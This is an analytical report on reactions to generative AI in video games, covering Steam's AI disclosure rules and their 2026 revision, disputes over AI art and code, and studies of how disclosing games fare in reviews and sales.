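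A recent experiment suggests that people also connect good art with human makers. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), 9,152 people looked at 50 pictures and judged whether a human or an AI had made them. They could not reliably tell, but they attributed their favourite picture to a human 22 percentage points more often than their other answers and the picture's general appearance would predict.

This happened with every picture in the study. AI-made pictures were slightly overrepresented among people's favourites. People who disliked AI art chose fewer AI-made favourites, but when they did choose one, they were more likely to think a human had made it. Players may similarly assume people made a game they enjoy, and look for signs of AI mainly when something about it disappoints them. If the same holds for code, a game that runs well gives players no reason to suspect an AI programmer. *Beauty Is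 Human* did not include code, so this is a guess.

Some Steam reviewers accept AI help but object when nobody has checked the results. A studio that tests AI-written code does this checking, usually without players noticing.

This explanation predicts that players will object to AI-written code when it fails and the developer seems not to have checked it. It does not explain objections of principle. Some players will reject an AI-made picture even after the studio has corrected it, because an artist didn't draw it, but they seldom reject working code because a programmer didn't write it. The difference between expression and function explains that contrast better.

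### When AI-written code does draw anger

A few of the 600 Steam reviews that Bazzaz and Cooper studied blamed technical problems on AI-written code. The researchers call these complaints relatively rare but give no count. One reviewer called a strategy game a bad attempt to combine AI slop with vibe coding, which the reviewer considered a method for people who have no idea how to make a game.

Another reviewer complained about a game whose multiplayer mode had had synchronisation errors for more than a year. In such games, each player's computer runs its own copy of the game world, and an error can make the copies diverge until the match becomes unplayable. The reviewer claimed that the developers had clearly been using only AI to write their code since a major update, and that AI was very clear in the artwork too.

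The reviewer had good evidence of a bug but not of who wrote the faulty code. Synchronisation errors were common long before generative AI. Signs of AI in the art seem to have made AI-written code a more believable explanation. A studio that uses AI for pictures may therefore get blamed for AI code too, even if it used none. In both reviews, the code became an issue because the game worked badly or seemed to come from someone who lacked the skill to make it work.

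In the autumn of 2026, AI-written code became the subject of its own dispute. VGC's *AI game mashup videos on social media spark debate and backlash* (2026) reported on 5 October that people were using the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 to combine pairs of well-known games. They reportedly used it to decompile both games, turning each finished program back into something closer to readable code. They then ran the games at the same time and displayed a character or object from one on top of the other. The code could also link actions, so that firing a bow in *Minecraft* appeared to make its hero fire one in *Elden Ring*. Other videos put skateboarding into *Call of Duty* and Super Mario into *Dark Souls*.

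Some viewers were amused or impressed. Others thought the videos were pointless or feared for the future of modding. Discount Mods, who makes mods for *Kingdom Hearts*, wrote on X that their current project might be their last because "I don't wanna be involved in an AI slop factory."

A developer called Kran, who openly uses AI to make mods, still called the mashups "pure slop" because their makers contributed nothing creative beyond choosing two games. Kran accepted AI as a tool for carrying out an idea, and so was objecting to how few ideas the mashups contained, not to AI-written code itself.

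Other critics did object to the code, arguing that AI tools can take shortcuts that cause problems later and that people who rely on the tools may not understand what they have made. A short video of a working mashup would not reveal these problems, which matter most to modders who have to maintain a project or build on someone else's.

Concerns about jobs and consent do not explain the mashup dispute well. Most modders work for free, so few of them stood to lose wages. The mashup makers used other companies' games without any sign of permission, but modders do that too, and the critics quoted by VGC complained about creativity, quality and understanding.

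People also read the code in open-source projects, where the source is public, anyone can propose a change, and experienced members review it before accepting it. In February 2026 Rémi Verschelde, who helps to lead development of the free game engine Godot, complained publicly that a flood of poor AI-written proposals was exhausting and demoralising the reviewers. AI had made proposals quick to write, but reviewers still had to spend time checking them and asking whether newcomers understood the code they were submitting and had tested it.

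The claim that code is easy to test and correct needs qualifying. Testing takes time, and in an open-source project the person who submits the code can leave most of that work to someone else. A reviewer may need hours to find a subtle mistake in a program that appears to work, while a player can see the problem with a bad picture at once.

Some projects have also restricted AI-written code for legal reasons. QEMU, a program that lets one kind of computer imitate another, is the basis for the original-Xbox emulator xemu. In 2025 it adopted a policy of declining contributions believed to contain AI-generated material. Contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their code under QEMU's licence, and the project considered it unclear whether anyone could do so for AI output. In this case, programmers' tradition of sharing led to a stricter rule, because sharing code depends on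 knowing who owns it and on what terms others can use it.

These cases mostly support two of the explanations together, that players rarely see code and that people react badly to work that seems careless. AI-written code drew anger when it visibly failed, when it produced a video that critics found empty, or when someone had to read it. Critics then described it in much the same terms that players use for AI art, including "slop". QEMU's policy shows that consent and ownership can matter to programmers, but it concerns contributors' legal duties rather than players' reactions to games.

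The cases give less evidence on whether players also value art more as personal expression. The experiments with posters and glasses make that likely, and it would explain why some players reject a flawless AI picture but accept working AI code. But most players have never had to compare the two in a particular game, because nobody has told them which of its code an AI wrote.

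## Where stores, awards and publishers draw the line between content and tools

Players seldom learn which parts of a game's code an AI wrote, partly because Steam does not make developers tell them. Valve's first disclosure rule, in January 2024, listed code alongside art and sound. Two years later the company limited the requirement to content that players consume, which excludes most AI help with programming. Some award organisers, publishers and studios are stricter, and a few reject AI even for rough pictures that only the studio will see.

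### Steam's rule and its revision

Valve's original concern was copyright. GameFromScratch's *Steam Makes Massive Update To AI Generation Policy* reproduces a letter from June 2023 in which Valve rejected a game for containing "art assets generated by artificial intelligence" that seemed to rely on other people's copyrighted material. In a public statement soon afterwards, reported by TechPowerUp, Valve discussed developers' rights to AI-made images, text and music but did not mention code.

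In January 2024 Valve began accepting most games that use AI, if developers describe the use in its content survey, which they complete before Valve reviews a game. Valve's announcement, quoted in *Valve welcomes AI games onto Steam* (Kerr, 2024), distinguishes two kinds of material. Pre-generated material is "any kind of content (art/code/sound/etc)" that a developer makes with AI's help during development. Live-generated material is what AI produces while the game runs. Developers who use live generation must also explain how they stop the AI from producing anything illegal. Valve refused to release games with live-generated sexual content for adults.

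The first rule therefore covered code. Valve used the answers partly to check that games contained nothing illegal or infringing, and code can infringe copyright just as a picture can. It also used them to show customers how a game uses AI, but code is less obviously relevant to that purpose.

In mid-January 2026, GameDiscoverCo noticed that Valve had rewritten Steam's AI disclosure form. The new text, quoted in GamingOnLinux's *Valve tweak Steam AI disclosure form for developers* (2026), concerns content that "ships with your game, and is consumed by players", such as artwork, sound, narrative and localization. Valve added that it knew many development programs now had AI tools built in, and that efficiency gains from them were "not the focus".

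| Use of AI | Rule of January 2024 | Form of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Art, sound or writing made during development | Disclose | Disclose if it ships with the game and players consume it |
| Marketing material | Not mentioned in the definition | Disclose |
| Code written during development | Disclose | Help from AI tools is "not the focus" |
| Content generated during play | Disclose and describe the safeguards | Disclose and describe the safeguards |
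| Code generated during play | Not mentioned separately | Disclose |

Valve's AI disclosure rules for Steam had listed code by name, and the revised version did not. GamingOnLinux called the change a sane clarification, while *Valve softens Steam AI disclosure* (McGlynn, 2026) presented it as a retreat. The written requirement did become narrower, but this may have changed little in practice, since few developers had been disclosing AI-generated code anyway.

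The new wording of Steam's disclosure form also doesn't clearly exempt AI coding tools. A programmer who accepts an AI tool's suggestion for the end of a line has gained some efficiency, but someone who vibe codes a whole game has shipped a program that AI wrote. Players experience the results whenever they press a button, and Valve has not said whether that counts as "consuming" the code. PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* could only presume that coding helpers fell outside the rule.

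According to The Nerd Stash, Valve does ask developers whether they use AI to generate "live content and/or code during gameplay". This is probably because reviewers can't inspect such code before the game's release.

For a time, Valve's public documentation conflicted with its new form on code. In March 2026, the documentation, *Content Survey*, still used the old definition, which included code. By November it matched the new form, according to The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026).

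The revised rule is easier to enforce. Valve said on 3 November 2026 that its reviewers check before release whether developers have properly disclosed their use of AI. Reviewers can compare a game's pictures and voices with the survey answers, but they can't easily tell from a compiled program whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Even with art, they can catch only what they recognise as AI-made.

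### Whether the rule created the division

Players were already angrier about art than about code when Valve introduced its rule. Early in 2024, PC Gamer's *31% of game developers already use generative AI* described artwork, writing and voices as the most controversial uses. Its examples were *Foamstars*, a Square Enix game whose developer said it had used the image generator Midjourney for 0.01% of the assets, and the synthetic voices in *The Finals*. The article noted that players could not see or hear AI help with code.

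For the next two years, Valve's written rule treated art and code alike. The disputes over *Black Ops 6*, *The Alters* and *Arc Raiders* all began in that period and concerned pictures, text or voices. If players had taken their priorities from Valve's rule, at least some of their anger should have been about code.

Developers also treated code differently from content. In April 2024 a commenter on the forum Hacker News pointed out that an analysis of early disclosures had no category for AI-written code, even though Valve required developers to disclose it. In December 2026 code still appeared in only 13.9% of disclosures for released games, according to *AI Disclosures*, a page run by Ichiro Lambe's company, We Love It. The figure for unreleased games was 17.1%, so some developers volunteer the information or have misunderstood the new form.

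Valve's revised AI disclosure requirements seem to reflect an existing division between content and tools. They probably also help preserve it, because players who would object to AI-written code are now even less likely to find out about it. OpenCritic's *Steam Quietly Changed Its Generative AI Disclosure Requirements for Developers* noted that the revision came slightly over a week after a row about the studio Larian, but the timing alone doesn't show that the row caused the revision.

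Many people in the industry want a broader disclosure rule than Valve's. PC Gamer's *Major industry survey finds that, surprise surprise, 9/10 game devs think generative* reports a 2026 survey by the trade site GamesIndustry.biz in which 88.4% of respondents thought Valve should make developers declare any use of generative AI. When asked about limiting disclosure to content that players consume, as Valve does, 48.7% disagreed, 32.1% agreed and the rest were unsure. Some respondents must have supported both positions, so they may not have thought much about the difference. But the result fits GameDiscoverCo's finding that most Steam users wanted developers to disclose coding helpers too.

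### What the disclosures contain

Developers write their disclosures in their own words. Yihan Zhang (2025), in a study that Bazzaz and Cooper summarise, analysed 584 disclosures from games released in 2024. Zhang used BERTopic, a program that groups texts by subject, and then read selected disclosures closely. Developers most often reported using AI for voices, visual assets, translation and support for the development process. Some wrote a single vague phrase, while others explained in detail what they had done, and Zhang found that this inconsistency left significant gaps in transparency.

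The problem did not end with the rule's first year. In the disclosures that fragwyz collected from games released up to mid-2026, the wording also differed between popular and obscure games:

| Feature of the disclosure | 138 games with at least 1,000 reviews | 400 games with fewer than 50 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 22 words | 13 words |
| One line of ten words or fewer | 13% | 35% |
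| Words that play down AI's role, such as "assist" | 59% | 41% |
| Assurance that people checked or refined the output | 21% | 12% |

A short, specific disclosure can be more useful to a buyer than a long, hedged one. Some large publishers write that generative AI "may have been used", which leaves a buyer unsure whether the game contains any. The maker of *Typical NPC*, a $100 visual novel that PC Gamer's *Steam Week in Review* treats as slop, disclosed in one sentence that AI had generated all of the game's images.

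Bazzaz and Cooper argue that a disclosure hurts developers who understate how much AI they used, because players compare the disclosure with the game. Valve could prevent some of this by asking separately about pictures, voices, music and translation, and about roughly how much of each is AI-made. Without such questions, *We Love It* had to sort the existing statements into 18 categories, and the developers of 6.3% of the released games with a disclosure named no specific use.

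### The dispute over labels

The best-known critic of the labels is Tim Sweeney, chief executive of Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite* and runs a store that competes with Steam. In November 2025 he wrote on X that an AI tag made no sense for game stores, because nearly all future production would involve AI. He joked that stores might as well make developers disclose their brand of shampoo, according to TweakTown.

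By June 2026, Epic CEO Tim Sweeney was accusing Valve of harming developers by requiring AI disclosures on Steam. He called the requirement "really irresponsible" and the label a "Scarlet Letter" that makes players "try to kill the game", as reported in Video Games Chronicle's *Epic Games CEO says it’s ‘really irresponsible’ of Steam*. In GamesRadar+'s *Epic Games boss Tim Sweeney doubles down on his critique*, he argued that Valve was taking opportunities away from small developers and enabling review bombing, in which many people post negative reviews to punish a game. He was still attacking the policy in October, according to Velasco's (2026) *Epic CEO Tim Sweeney Attacks Valve's Steam AI Disclosures In Heated Rant*.

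Sweeney's two arguments weaken each other. If nearly every game had the label, players could hardly use it to single out a few for punishment. The label can do the harm he describes only while many games don't have it, and during that time it also gives buyers some information.

His prediction has not come true so far, at least for the content that the label covers. CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026) reports that figure for October 2026, and a yes-or-no label is most useful for telling games apart when about half of them have it. The share is much lower among games with many reviews. Valve's revision also addresses part of the objection, since a studio can use AI throughout production without showing players any AI-made content. If AI art becomes nearly universal, a yes-or-no label will be useless, but a description of what AI made could still help someone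 choose.

The claim about harm is more plausible. Some Steam reviewers who enjoyed a game do still vote it down because it has AI art. Wiesinger and colleagues found at least one AI-related word in 24% of negative reviews of labelled games, compared with 14% for unlabelled games, though they could not show that the label caused the difference. A developer who used AI for one poster also gets the same heading on the store page as one who generated everything. That is a good reason to make the labels more precise, but not to remove them, because players who care how a game was made would then have to guess.

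Supporters of the labels mostly argue that buyers should be able to decide for themselves. The composer Joris de Man said that players have a right to know, and the developer Mike Bithell called the case for less-informed customers "a wild stance", according to The Dispute Index. In PCGamesN's *Valve dev counters calls to scrap Steam AI disclosures* (2025), an artist at Valve argued that disclosure threatens only people with "low effort" products. This is overstated, because some players reject AI art no matter how much effort went into the rest of the game. Techdirt's *No, Tim Sweeney, Valve Isn’t ‘Irresponsible’ For Having An AI Disclosure Tag* (2026) accused Sweeney of treating opacity as a strategy.

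Sweeney's concern for small developers also leaves out those who pay artists or draw everything themselves. Without AI disclosures, they would lose one of the few ways to distinguish their games from cheaper AI-made ones. Epic also has an interest in the outcome, because its store showed no comparable disclosure in November 2025.

The argument for informing buyers applies to code as well as art. In Stuff's *Are video game developers using AI* (2026), researchers from the University of Melbourne complain that buyers have no reliable way to learn whether AI contributed to any part of a game, including its code. Someone who objects to AI companies' training methods or energy use has the same reason to want to know about code as about pictures. Valve's current rule helps buyers who care about what they see and hear, but does little for buyers with these objections.

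### The cost of admitting AI use

Schilke and Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* (2025) supports Sweeney's view that disclosure has a downside. In its thirteen experiments, admitting AI use lowered trust. The experiments were not about games, but the tasks ranged from writing messages to making art, and the people and organisations included professors, managers, analysts, creative workers and investment funds.

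Schilke and Reimann argue that trust falls because people see AI use as illegitimate, a departure from how someone ought to do the job. The effect went beyond a general dislike of algorithms, and it appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, trust still fell when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the output. This is discouraging for the many successful game developers who put such reassurances in their disclosures.

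Exposure by a third party reduced trust even more than disclosure did, so a studio deciding whether to disclose has to weigh a certain loss against a larger but uncertain one. If disclosure reduces trust by an amount *d* and exposure reduces it by a larger amount *e*, staying silent loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below *d*/*e*. If exposure did twice as much damage, for example, a studio that cared only about its reputation would stay silent unless it thought the chance of exposure was at least 50%.

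A studio's use of generative AI is fairly likely to be exposed if a picture shows a hand with six fingers or a chatbot's greeting appears in the dialogue. The chance is close to zero for code, so studios have little reason to disclose it. Valve's original rule on code would therefore have been hard to enforce even if every developer had known about it.

Game studios may not lose as much trust as the people in the experiments did, and players may become used to disclosures. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more common. They suggest that a compulsory disclosure rule can work if it is strictly enforced, because people risk being exposed. If Valve dropped its rule, players would still search for AI content, and others would more often reveal a studio's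 use of it, which is worse for the studio than disclosing it.

### Placeholders and concept art

Valve's line between content and tools is hard to apply to images that developers generate with AI but use only during production. PC Gamer gives the example of an artist who uses Photoshop's AI fill tool on concept art that the public will never see.

In December 2025, the Indie Game Awards gave *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, a role-playing game by the French studio Sandfall Interactive, the prizes for Game of the Year and best debut, then withdrew both within days. The organisers said that a Sandfall representative had agreed, when submitting the game, that the studio had used no generative AI in development. On the day of the ceremony, the studio confirmed that it had used generative AI.

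Sandfall told the Spanish newspaper *El País* that some team members had briefly tried AI tools in 2022 to make temporary textures. It said it missed a few of these in quality checks before release and replaced them within five days with the intended textures. The game's director, Guillaume Broche, later said the team had tried the technology, disliked it and made everything in the game by hand.

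This account is believable, since 11 bit studios made the same kind of mistake with *The Alters*, and the quick replacement suggests that finished textures were already available. But it doesn't address the organisers' reason for disqualifying the game. They acknowledged that the studio had removed the textures, but their rule covered development as well as the finished product. Steam's current form would have required the studio to disclose the textures only because some reached players.

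A rule against any generative AI in development, taken literally, also excludes games whose programmers used a coding assistant. About 17% of all respondents to GDC's 2026 survey use AI for code, so strict enforcement could disqualify many entrants. The organisers acted over art that players had found and the studio had admitted to. AI-written code would have been much harder for them to discover. The Game Awards, a larger ceremony, had named *Clair Obscur* its game of the year a week earlier and let the result stand.

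In December 2025, Swen Vincke, the head of *Baldur's Gate 3* developer Larian Studios in Belgium, told Bloomberg that the studio used generative AI to explore ideas, prepare presentations, develop concept art and write placeholder text. He said that its next game, *Divinity*, would contain no AI-generated content, but the use of AI for concept art still angered many fans and some artists. Vincke replied that Larian was not replacing its concept artists. He said that they used AI for early references and rough compositions, much as they used art books or image searches, and then drew their own work.

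Critics of this practice say that artists make many of a game's creative decisions during concept art. If an AI image suggests the shape of a monster, some of its influence may survive even if a person redraws every line. Vincke's comparison with image searches is reasonable in that artists have always borrowed ideas from existing pictures. But unlike a search, an image generator doesn't lead artists to work by someone they can name and credit.

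In January 2026 Larian stopped using generative AI for concept art. Vincke said in a Reddit question-and-answer session that this would leave no doubt about where the art came from. He added that other departments were still trying AI as a way to test ideas faster. Larian now draws the line between art and other work, although the form that Valve published a week later did not cover AI-assisted concept art like Larian's.

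Tim Bender, chief executive of Hooded Horse, which publishes strategy games such as *Manor Lords*, told Kotaku in January 2026 that the company's contracts forbid AI-generated assets in its games. He also advises developers not to use AI for placeholders, because one forgotten picture is enough to cause trouble. After *The Alters* and *Clair Obscur*, this is sensible advice even for a studio with no moral objection to AI. Bender was talking about art, and a ban on assets does not by itself prevent a programmer from using a coding assistant.

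Some developers disclose more than Valve requires. Crystal Dynamics put an AI disclosure on the Steam page of its *Tomb Raider* remake but described the finished content as "human-crafted". Techdirt's *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds* expresses confusion at this, because under the revised rule a game needs no disclosure if neither it nor its marketing contains AI-made content. If the studio's description is accurate, it could have left out the disclosure and avoided the controversy.

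### Studios that refuse to use AI

Some studios avoid these distinctions by promising not to use generative AI at all. Grayson (2026) collects their statements in *All The Video Game Studios That Refuse To Use Generative AI*, on the news site Aftermath, and was still adding to the list in November. The studio Achtung Autobahn wrote only "AI sucks." The statements are voluntary and vary as much as the disclosures on Steam do.

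Most of the reasons concern art. Abandoned Sheep drew false accusations over both its original store picture and the replacement. It calls *Schrodinger's Cat Burglar* "gen AI-free, top to bottom" and asks why anyone should care about art that its maker couldn't be bothered to create. Aetheric Games, the developer of *Temple Of Snek*, argues that users cannot verify whether AI companies obtained their training material legally or were fair to the workers who label and moderate it. It also objects to the energy that AI uses, and concludes that it must treat all AI-generated content as unethical.

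None of these three statements mentions code. "Top to bottom" naturally includes it, and Aetheric's objections also apply to it, because code models need training data, human labour and electricity too. The statement by À La Mode Games, the maker of *Sorry We're Closed*, that avoiding AI is easier for it than using it also covers code. A narrower promise, such as one to publish no AI assets, would leave a studio free to use AI for programming, and players would have to ask whether it did.

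A promise not to use AI is also harder to keep and to check when it covers code. A studio can turn off the AI assistants in its own software, but it will rarely know whether AI wrote part of the engine or libraries it builds on. Artists can publish sketches and early versions to show how they made a picture. Few commercial studios publish the history of their code, and even a complete history does not show whether a person typed each line or accepted an AI suggestion.

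## Reviews and sales of games that disclose AI use

Tim Sweeney's main complaint about Steam's AI label is that it turns players against games that would otherwise do well. Games with the label do get worse reviews on average, and they probably sell fewer copies than similar games without it. But developers who use generative AI differ from those who don't, as do their games, so these comparisons don't show how much harm the label itself does.

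### The gap in recommendation rates

On Steam, the recommendation rate is the share of reviews that give a thumbs up rather than a thumbs down. Bazzaz and Cooper compared the rates in 166,745 English-language reviews of 5,970 games that disclose AI use and 341,447 English-language reviews of 5,186 games that Steam users had tagged as procedurally generated. They chose procedural generation because it also automates content creation, but players have come to accept it.

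The recommendation rate was 68.4% for the AI-disclosing games and 86.3% for the procedurally generated ones. The gap was similar when a language model classified the reviews by their wording, with 53% positive for the AI-disclosing games and 69% for the procedurally generated ones. A few widely reviewed games could have produced this result, so Bazzaz and Cooper also averaged the scores for each game with at least ten reviews, and the AI-disclosing games still did worse.

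Open complaints about AI explain very little of the gap. Only 4.7% of the AI-disclosing group's reviews mention generative AI, and about half of those recommend the game. Excluding them would raise the group's recommendation rate from 68.4% to 69.3%. Many of the other negative reviewers probably disliked the game for other reasons.

The gap varies greatly between kinds of games and reviewers:

| Reviews included | Procedurally generated games | AI-disclosing games | Gap in percentage points |
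|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86.3% | 68.4% | 17.9 |
| Paid games | 86.9% | 78.9% | 8.0 |
| Free games | 83.1% | 50.1% | 33.0 |
| Early access games | 85.8% | 77.8% | 8.0 |
| Finished games | 86.8% | 65.7% | 21.1 |
| Reviewer had played at least two hours | 91.0% | 79.5% | 11.5 |
| Action games | 87.8% | 60.3% | 27.5 |
| Casual games | 84.8% | 78.4% | 6.4 |
| Adventure games | 82.8% | 80.5% | 2.3 |
| Simulation games | 75.4% | 73.8% | 1.6 |

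The gap was also large for role-playing games (about 22 points) and strategy games (about 19), but it nearly disappeared for adventure and simulation games. This variation suggests that players don't simply mark down any game with an AI label.

In the genre comparison, AI-disclosing games in Steam's "Free To Play" genre scored slightly higher than other games, at 74.5% compared with 73.1%, even though free AI-disclosing games as a whole scored only 50.1%. This is probably because Bazzaz and Cooper counted each game in only one genre, so a free shooter could appear under "Action" instead. Badly received free games may therefore also explain much of the gap in action games.

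Reviewers of AI-disclosing games had typically played for 148 minutes when they wrote their reviews, compared with 370 minutes for reviewers of the other games. Steam generally refunds a game only if the buyer has played for less than two hours. When Bazzaz and Cooper excluded reviews by people who had played for less than that, the positive-review rate rose by 10.4 percentage points for the AI-disclosing games and by 4.3 for the others. They conclude that many of the negative reviews came from players who quickly rejected the game or its use of AI. Either is possible, since people also give up early on bad games that don't use AI.

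### How free games affect the gap

Free games make up a larger part of the AI group, and their reviews are much worse. The published rates show how much this matters. If *f* is the share of the AI group's reviews that are of free games, then:

78.9 × (1 − *f*) + 50.1 × *f* = 68.4

This gives *f* = 10.5 / 28.8, or about 36%. The same calculation for the procedurally generated games gives 0.6 / 3.8, or about 16%.

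If only 16% of the AI group's reviews were of free games, as in the comparison group, its overall rate would be 0.84 × 78.9 + 0.16 × 50.1, or about 74%. The gap would fall from 18 points to about 12, so the mix of free and paid games would account for roughly a third of the 18-point gap.

The adjustment could also go the other way, by assuming that 36% of the procedurally generated games' reviews were of free games. That group's rate would then fall only to about 85.5%, and the gap would still be 17 points. The two adjustments give different results because the AI-disclosing games are 33 points behind among free games and 8 points behind among paid ones. Any overall figure therefore depends heavily on the share of reviews that are of free games, so giving the two gaps separately is more informative. The 8-point gap is more relevant to a developer who plans to charge for a game.

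Bazzaz and Cooper suggest that players judge AI use harshly in free games because they see little investment in those games. Protesting is also easier with free games, because someone who dislikes AI art can download one, play it briefly and post a negative review without buying anything. People who avoid a paid game because of its AI disclosure usually don't review it, so reviews of paid games may understate how many players object.

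Bazzaz and Cooper think early access games did better because players forgive AI content in an unfinished game, and some reviewers did say they assumed the art was temporary. But the mix of free and paid games might also explain the difference. In the extreme case where all the reviews of free AI-disclosing games were of finished games, the paid finished games would have a recommendation rate of around 80%, slightly better than the early access games.

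### The regression

Bazzaz and Cooper also used logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how several factors at once are related to a yes-or-no outcome, in this case whether a reviewer recommended the game. They accounted for whether the game was free, whether it was in early access and how long the reviewer had played.

The odds of a positive review (the number of positive reviews for each negative one) were 37% lower for an AI-disclosing game than for a procedurally generated game that was similar in these three respects, an odds ratio of 0.63. The model also included a term for how this difference varied between free and paid games, with a further odds ratio of 0.36. This matches the raw rates for free and paid games, which suggests that the odds ratio for AI disclosure is 0.63 for paid games and about 0.23 (0.63 × 0.36) for free ones.

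An odds ratio can make a difference look larger than it is. The procedurally generated paid games had a recommendation rate of 86.9%, or about 6.6 positive reviews for each negative one. Multiplying 6.6 by the odds ratio of 0.63 gives about 4.2, or a rate of 81%, so the adjusted gap for paid games is about 6 percentage points. For free games, the same calculation lowers the rate from 83% to about 53%.

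The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.62 to 0.64, is probably too narrow. Reviews of the same game tend to resemble one another, so a thousand reviews of one game provide less information about AI-disclosing games in general than one review each of a thousand games. The adjustment for playing time is also questionable, because if bad AI art makes people stop playing, comparing only reviewers who played equally long removes part of the effect the model is supposed to measure.

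The comparison group is a bigger problem. Steam users add the "procedural generation" tag by voting, so a game needs enough interested players to get it. The tagged games came out between 2010 and 2025, while nearly all of the AI-disclosing games came out in 2024 or 2025, so the developers of many tagged games have had years to fix faults and build a following. Paid games with the tag also cost more, averaging $14.70 compared with $10.23 for paid games that disclose AI use. The regression doesn't control for any of these differences. The results show that AI-disclosing games get worse reviews than an established and well-liked kind of game, but the gap with ordinary new releases may be smaller.

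### Two smaller studies

Wiesinger and colleagues tried to choose more similar games. They started with 602 games and 50,153 reviews, and looked for unlabelled games with between 30 and 5,000 reviews in the categories most common among the AI-labelled ones, such as simulation and adventure. For the main analysis, they kept only games with at least 30 negative reviews, which left 70 labelled games and 19 unlabelled ones.

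The study compared the language of the reviews, not the recommendation rates. AI-related words were about 5 points more common in negative reviews of labelled games, but the confidence interval includes zero. The word list also includes general criticisms such as "lazy" and "sloppy", which people also use about games made without AI.

Reviews of labelled games also had a less positive tone, scoring 69.3 on a language-analysis software scale, compared with 75.3 for unlabelled games. The confidence interval for this difference, 5.1 to 6.8 points, is surprisingly narrow for a comparison with so few unlabelled games. It seems to treat every review as independent, while the interval for AI-related words correctly allows for differences between games.

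Madanamootoo and Alla's conclusion was more favourable: players receive games that disclose AI use about as well as the rest of the catalogue. They took their groups of games from the data Wiesinger and colleagues published, so the two studies are not independent. They looked up each game's reviews and estimated number of owners in another database, which covered 86 of the 200 randomly chosen recent labelled games and 54 of the 93 unlabelled ones.

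| Measure | Labelled games released since 2024 | Older games that added the label later | Unlabelled games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of positive reviews | 85.9% | 84.6% | 97.8% |
| Games with at least 95% positive reviews | 14.1% | 7.0% | 79.2% |
| Games with an estimated 100,000 or more owners | 15.1% | 39.4% | 24.1% |

In these figures, labelled games do much worse than unlabelled ones. Madanamootoo and Alla reasonably decline to draw that conclusion, because every unlabelled game in the sample had at least 80% positive reviews, making the group far too successful to represent ordinary games. The high ratings may also explain why Wiesinger and colleagues found so few unlabelled games with 30 negative reviews.

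The claim that labelled games are typical of the catalogue is not well supported either. Madanamootoo and Alla did not calculate the catalogue's median, and relied instead on 85.9% being within the range Steam calls "Very Positive". The labelled games were also relatively visible, because the original researchers selected games partly by their number of reviews and the database often lacked very small and recent releases. The result therefore provides little information about the many AI-disclosing games that hardly anyone plays.

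Both authors also have a commercial interest in the subject. Madanamootoo co-founded Gamers Home, a platform that uses AI to write production plans for independent developers, and Alla co-founded Kairos AI. The paper declares Madanamootoo's conflict of interest and reports several findings unfavourable to AI, including the large gap with the unlabelled games. But its favourable conclusion about reviews still needs a better comparison to support it.

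### Game Oracle's estimate of lost sales

The best-known attempt to estimate how AI use affects sales is *AI in Games* (Burton, 2025), by Ross Burton, head of data at the market research company Game Oracle. Sales figures are usually known only to the developer, so Burton used the number of reviews in the first month after release as a substitute. He asked how many more or fewer reviews a game would get if its developer used AI.

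Burton's analysis excluded spam and free games. It covered 9,879 games released between January and October 2025, of which 17.9% disclosed AI use, according to PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam*. The unadjusted differences were modest. Notebookcheck's *Study suggests AI is hurting video game sales* reports that the typical AI-disclosing game got four reviews in its first month, and the typical game without a disclosure got seven. Among games with at least 100 reviews, the median rating was 84.6% for those that disclosed AI use and 88.3% for the others. Nearly 20% of the AI-disclosing games had no reviews, compared with 15% of the others, according to Tech4Gamers' *AI Use In Games Leads To 40-60% Drop In Sales, Study Reveals*.

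Burton's difference of about four points in ratings is much smaller than the 18 points in Bazzaz and Cooper's comparison. Burton's is the better estimate for a developer who plans to sell a new game, because he compared new paid games with other new paid games. But it applies only to games that received at least 100 reviews, and most games that disclose AI use never receive that many.

Burton then tried to separate the effect of AI from other influences, starting with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows show what the analyst thinks affects what. Analysts use these graphs to identify confounders, which here are factors that affect both the use of AI and the number of reviews. For example, a beginner may be more likely to use AI because they can't draw, and also more likely to sell few copies because nobody knows their work. In a simple comparison, some of the effects of inexperience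 would look like effects of AI.

Burton's statistical model controlled for publishing support, developer experience and genre. After these adjustments, games that disclosed AI use had about 53% fewer reviews than games that did not.

Some press reports presented the 53% drop in reviews as a drop in sales. Sarnowski wrote that games using AI sell about half as many copies, and Tech4Gamers put a drop in sales in its headline. Reviews are a reasonable guide to sales, but the two drops are equal only if buyers of games with and without AI disclosures are equally likely to write reviews. People angry about AI may be more likely to post one, in which case the loss of sales would be larger than 53%. It would be smaller if buyers of games that disclose AI use lose interest sooner and don't review them.

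The numbers are also small for most games. If each review represents about 30 sales, as fragwyz assumes, a game with four reviews has sold about 120 copies and one with seven has sold about 210, so both would be commercial failures.

The estimated loss was larger for established developers, at 40% to 60% according to Tech4Gamers. Game Oracle concluded that AI makes no difference to low-quality games, which is plausible because few people would have bought them anyway. But the experienced studios that used AI in 2025 may also have been under the most pressure to cut costs, and spending less on the rest of the game could have reduced sales too.

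Notebookcheck points out that the main influences the analysis could not measure well are budget, marketing and quality. A team with little money is more likely to generate its art with AI and less able to advertise. Whether a game has a publisher is only a rough guide to its budget, since publishers range from tiny firms to multinationals.

Game Oracle tried to calculate how strong a hidden influence would have to be to account for the result. According to the passage quoted by PC Gamer, it would have to multiply the odds of AI use by 2.7 and reduce reviews by 22%. Taken literally, these figures can't explain a 53% loss, because a factor that reduces reviews by 22% can't create a larger gap than that, even if every AI-disclosing game has it and no other game does. The figures may instead describe when the result would stop being statistically significant. Either way, a shortage of money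 could easily have effects that large, so the calculation doesn't rule out a substantial role for budget.

Game Oracle also goes beyond the evidence when it calls the whole difference an "AI stigma". Burton set out to measure the total effect of using AI, which includes any harm from ugly pictures or robotic voices. A player who skips a game because its screenshots look bad may never have noticed the label.

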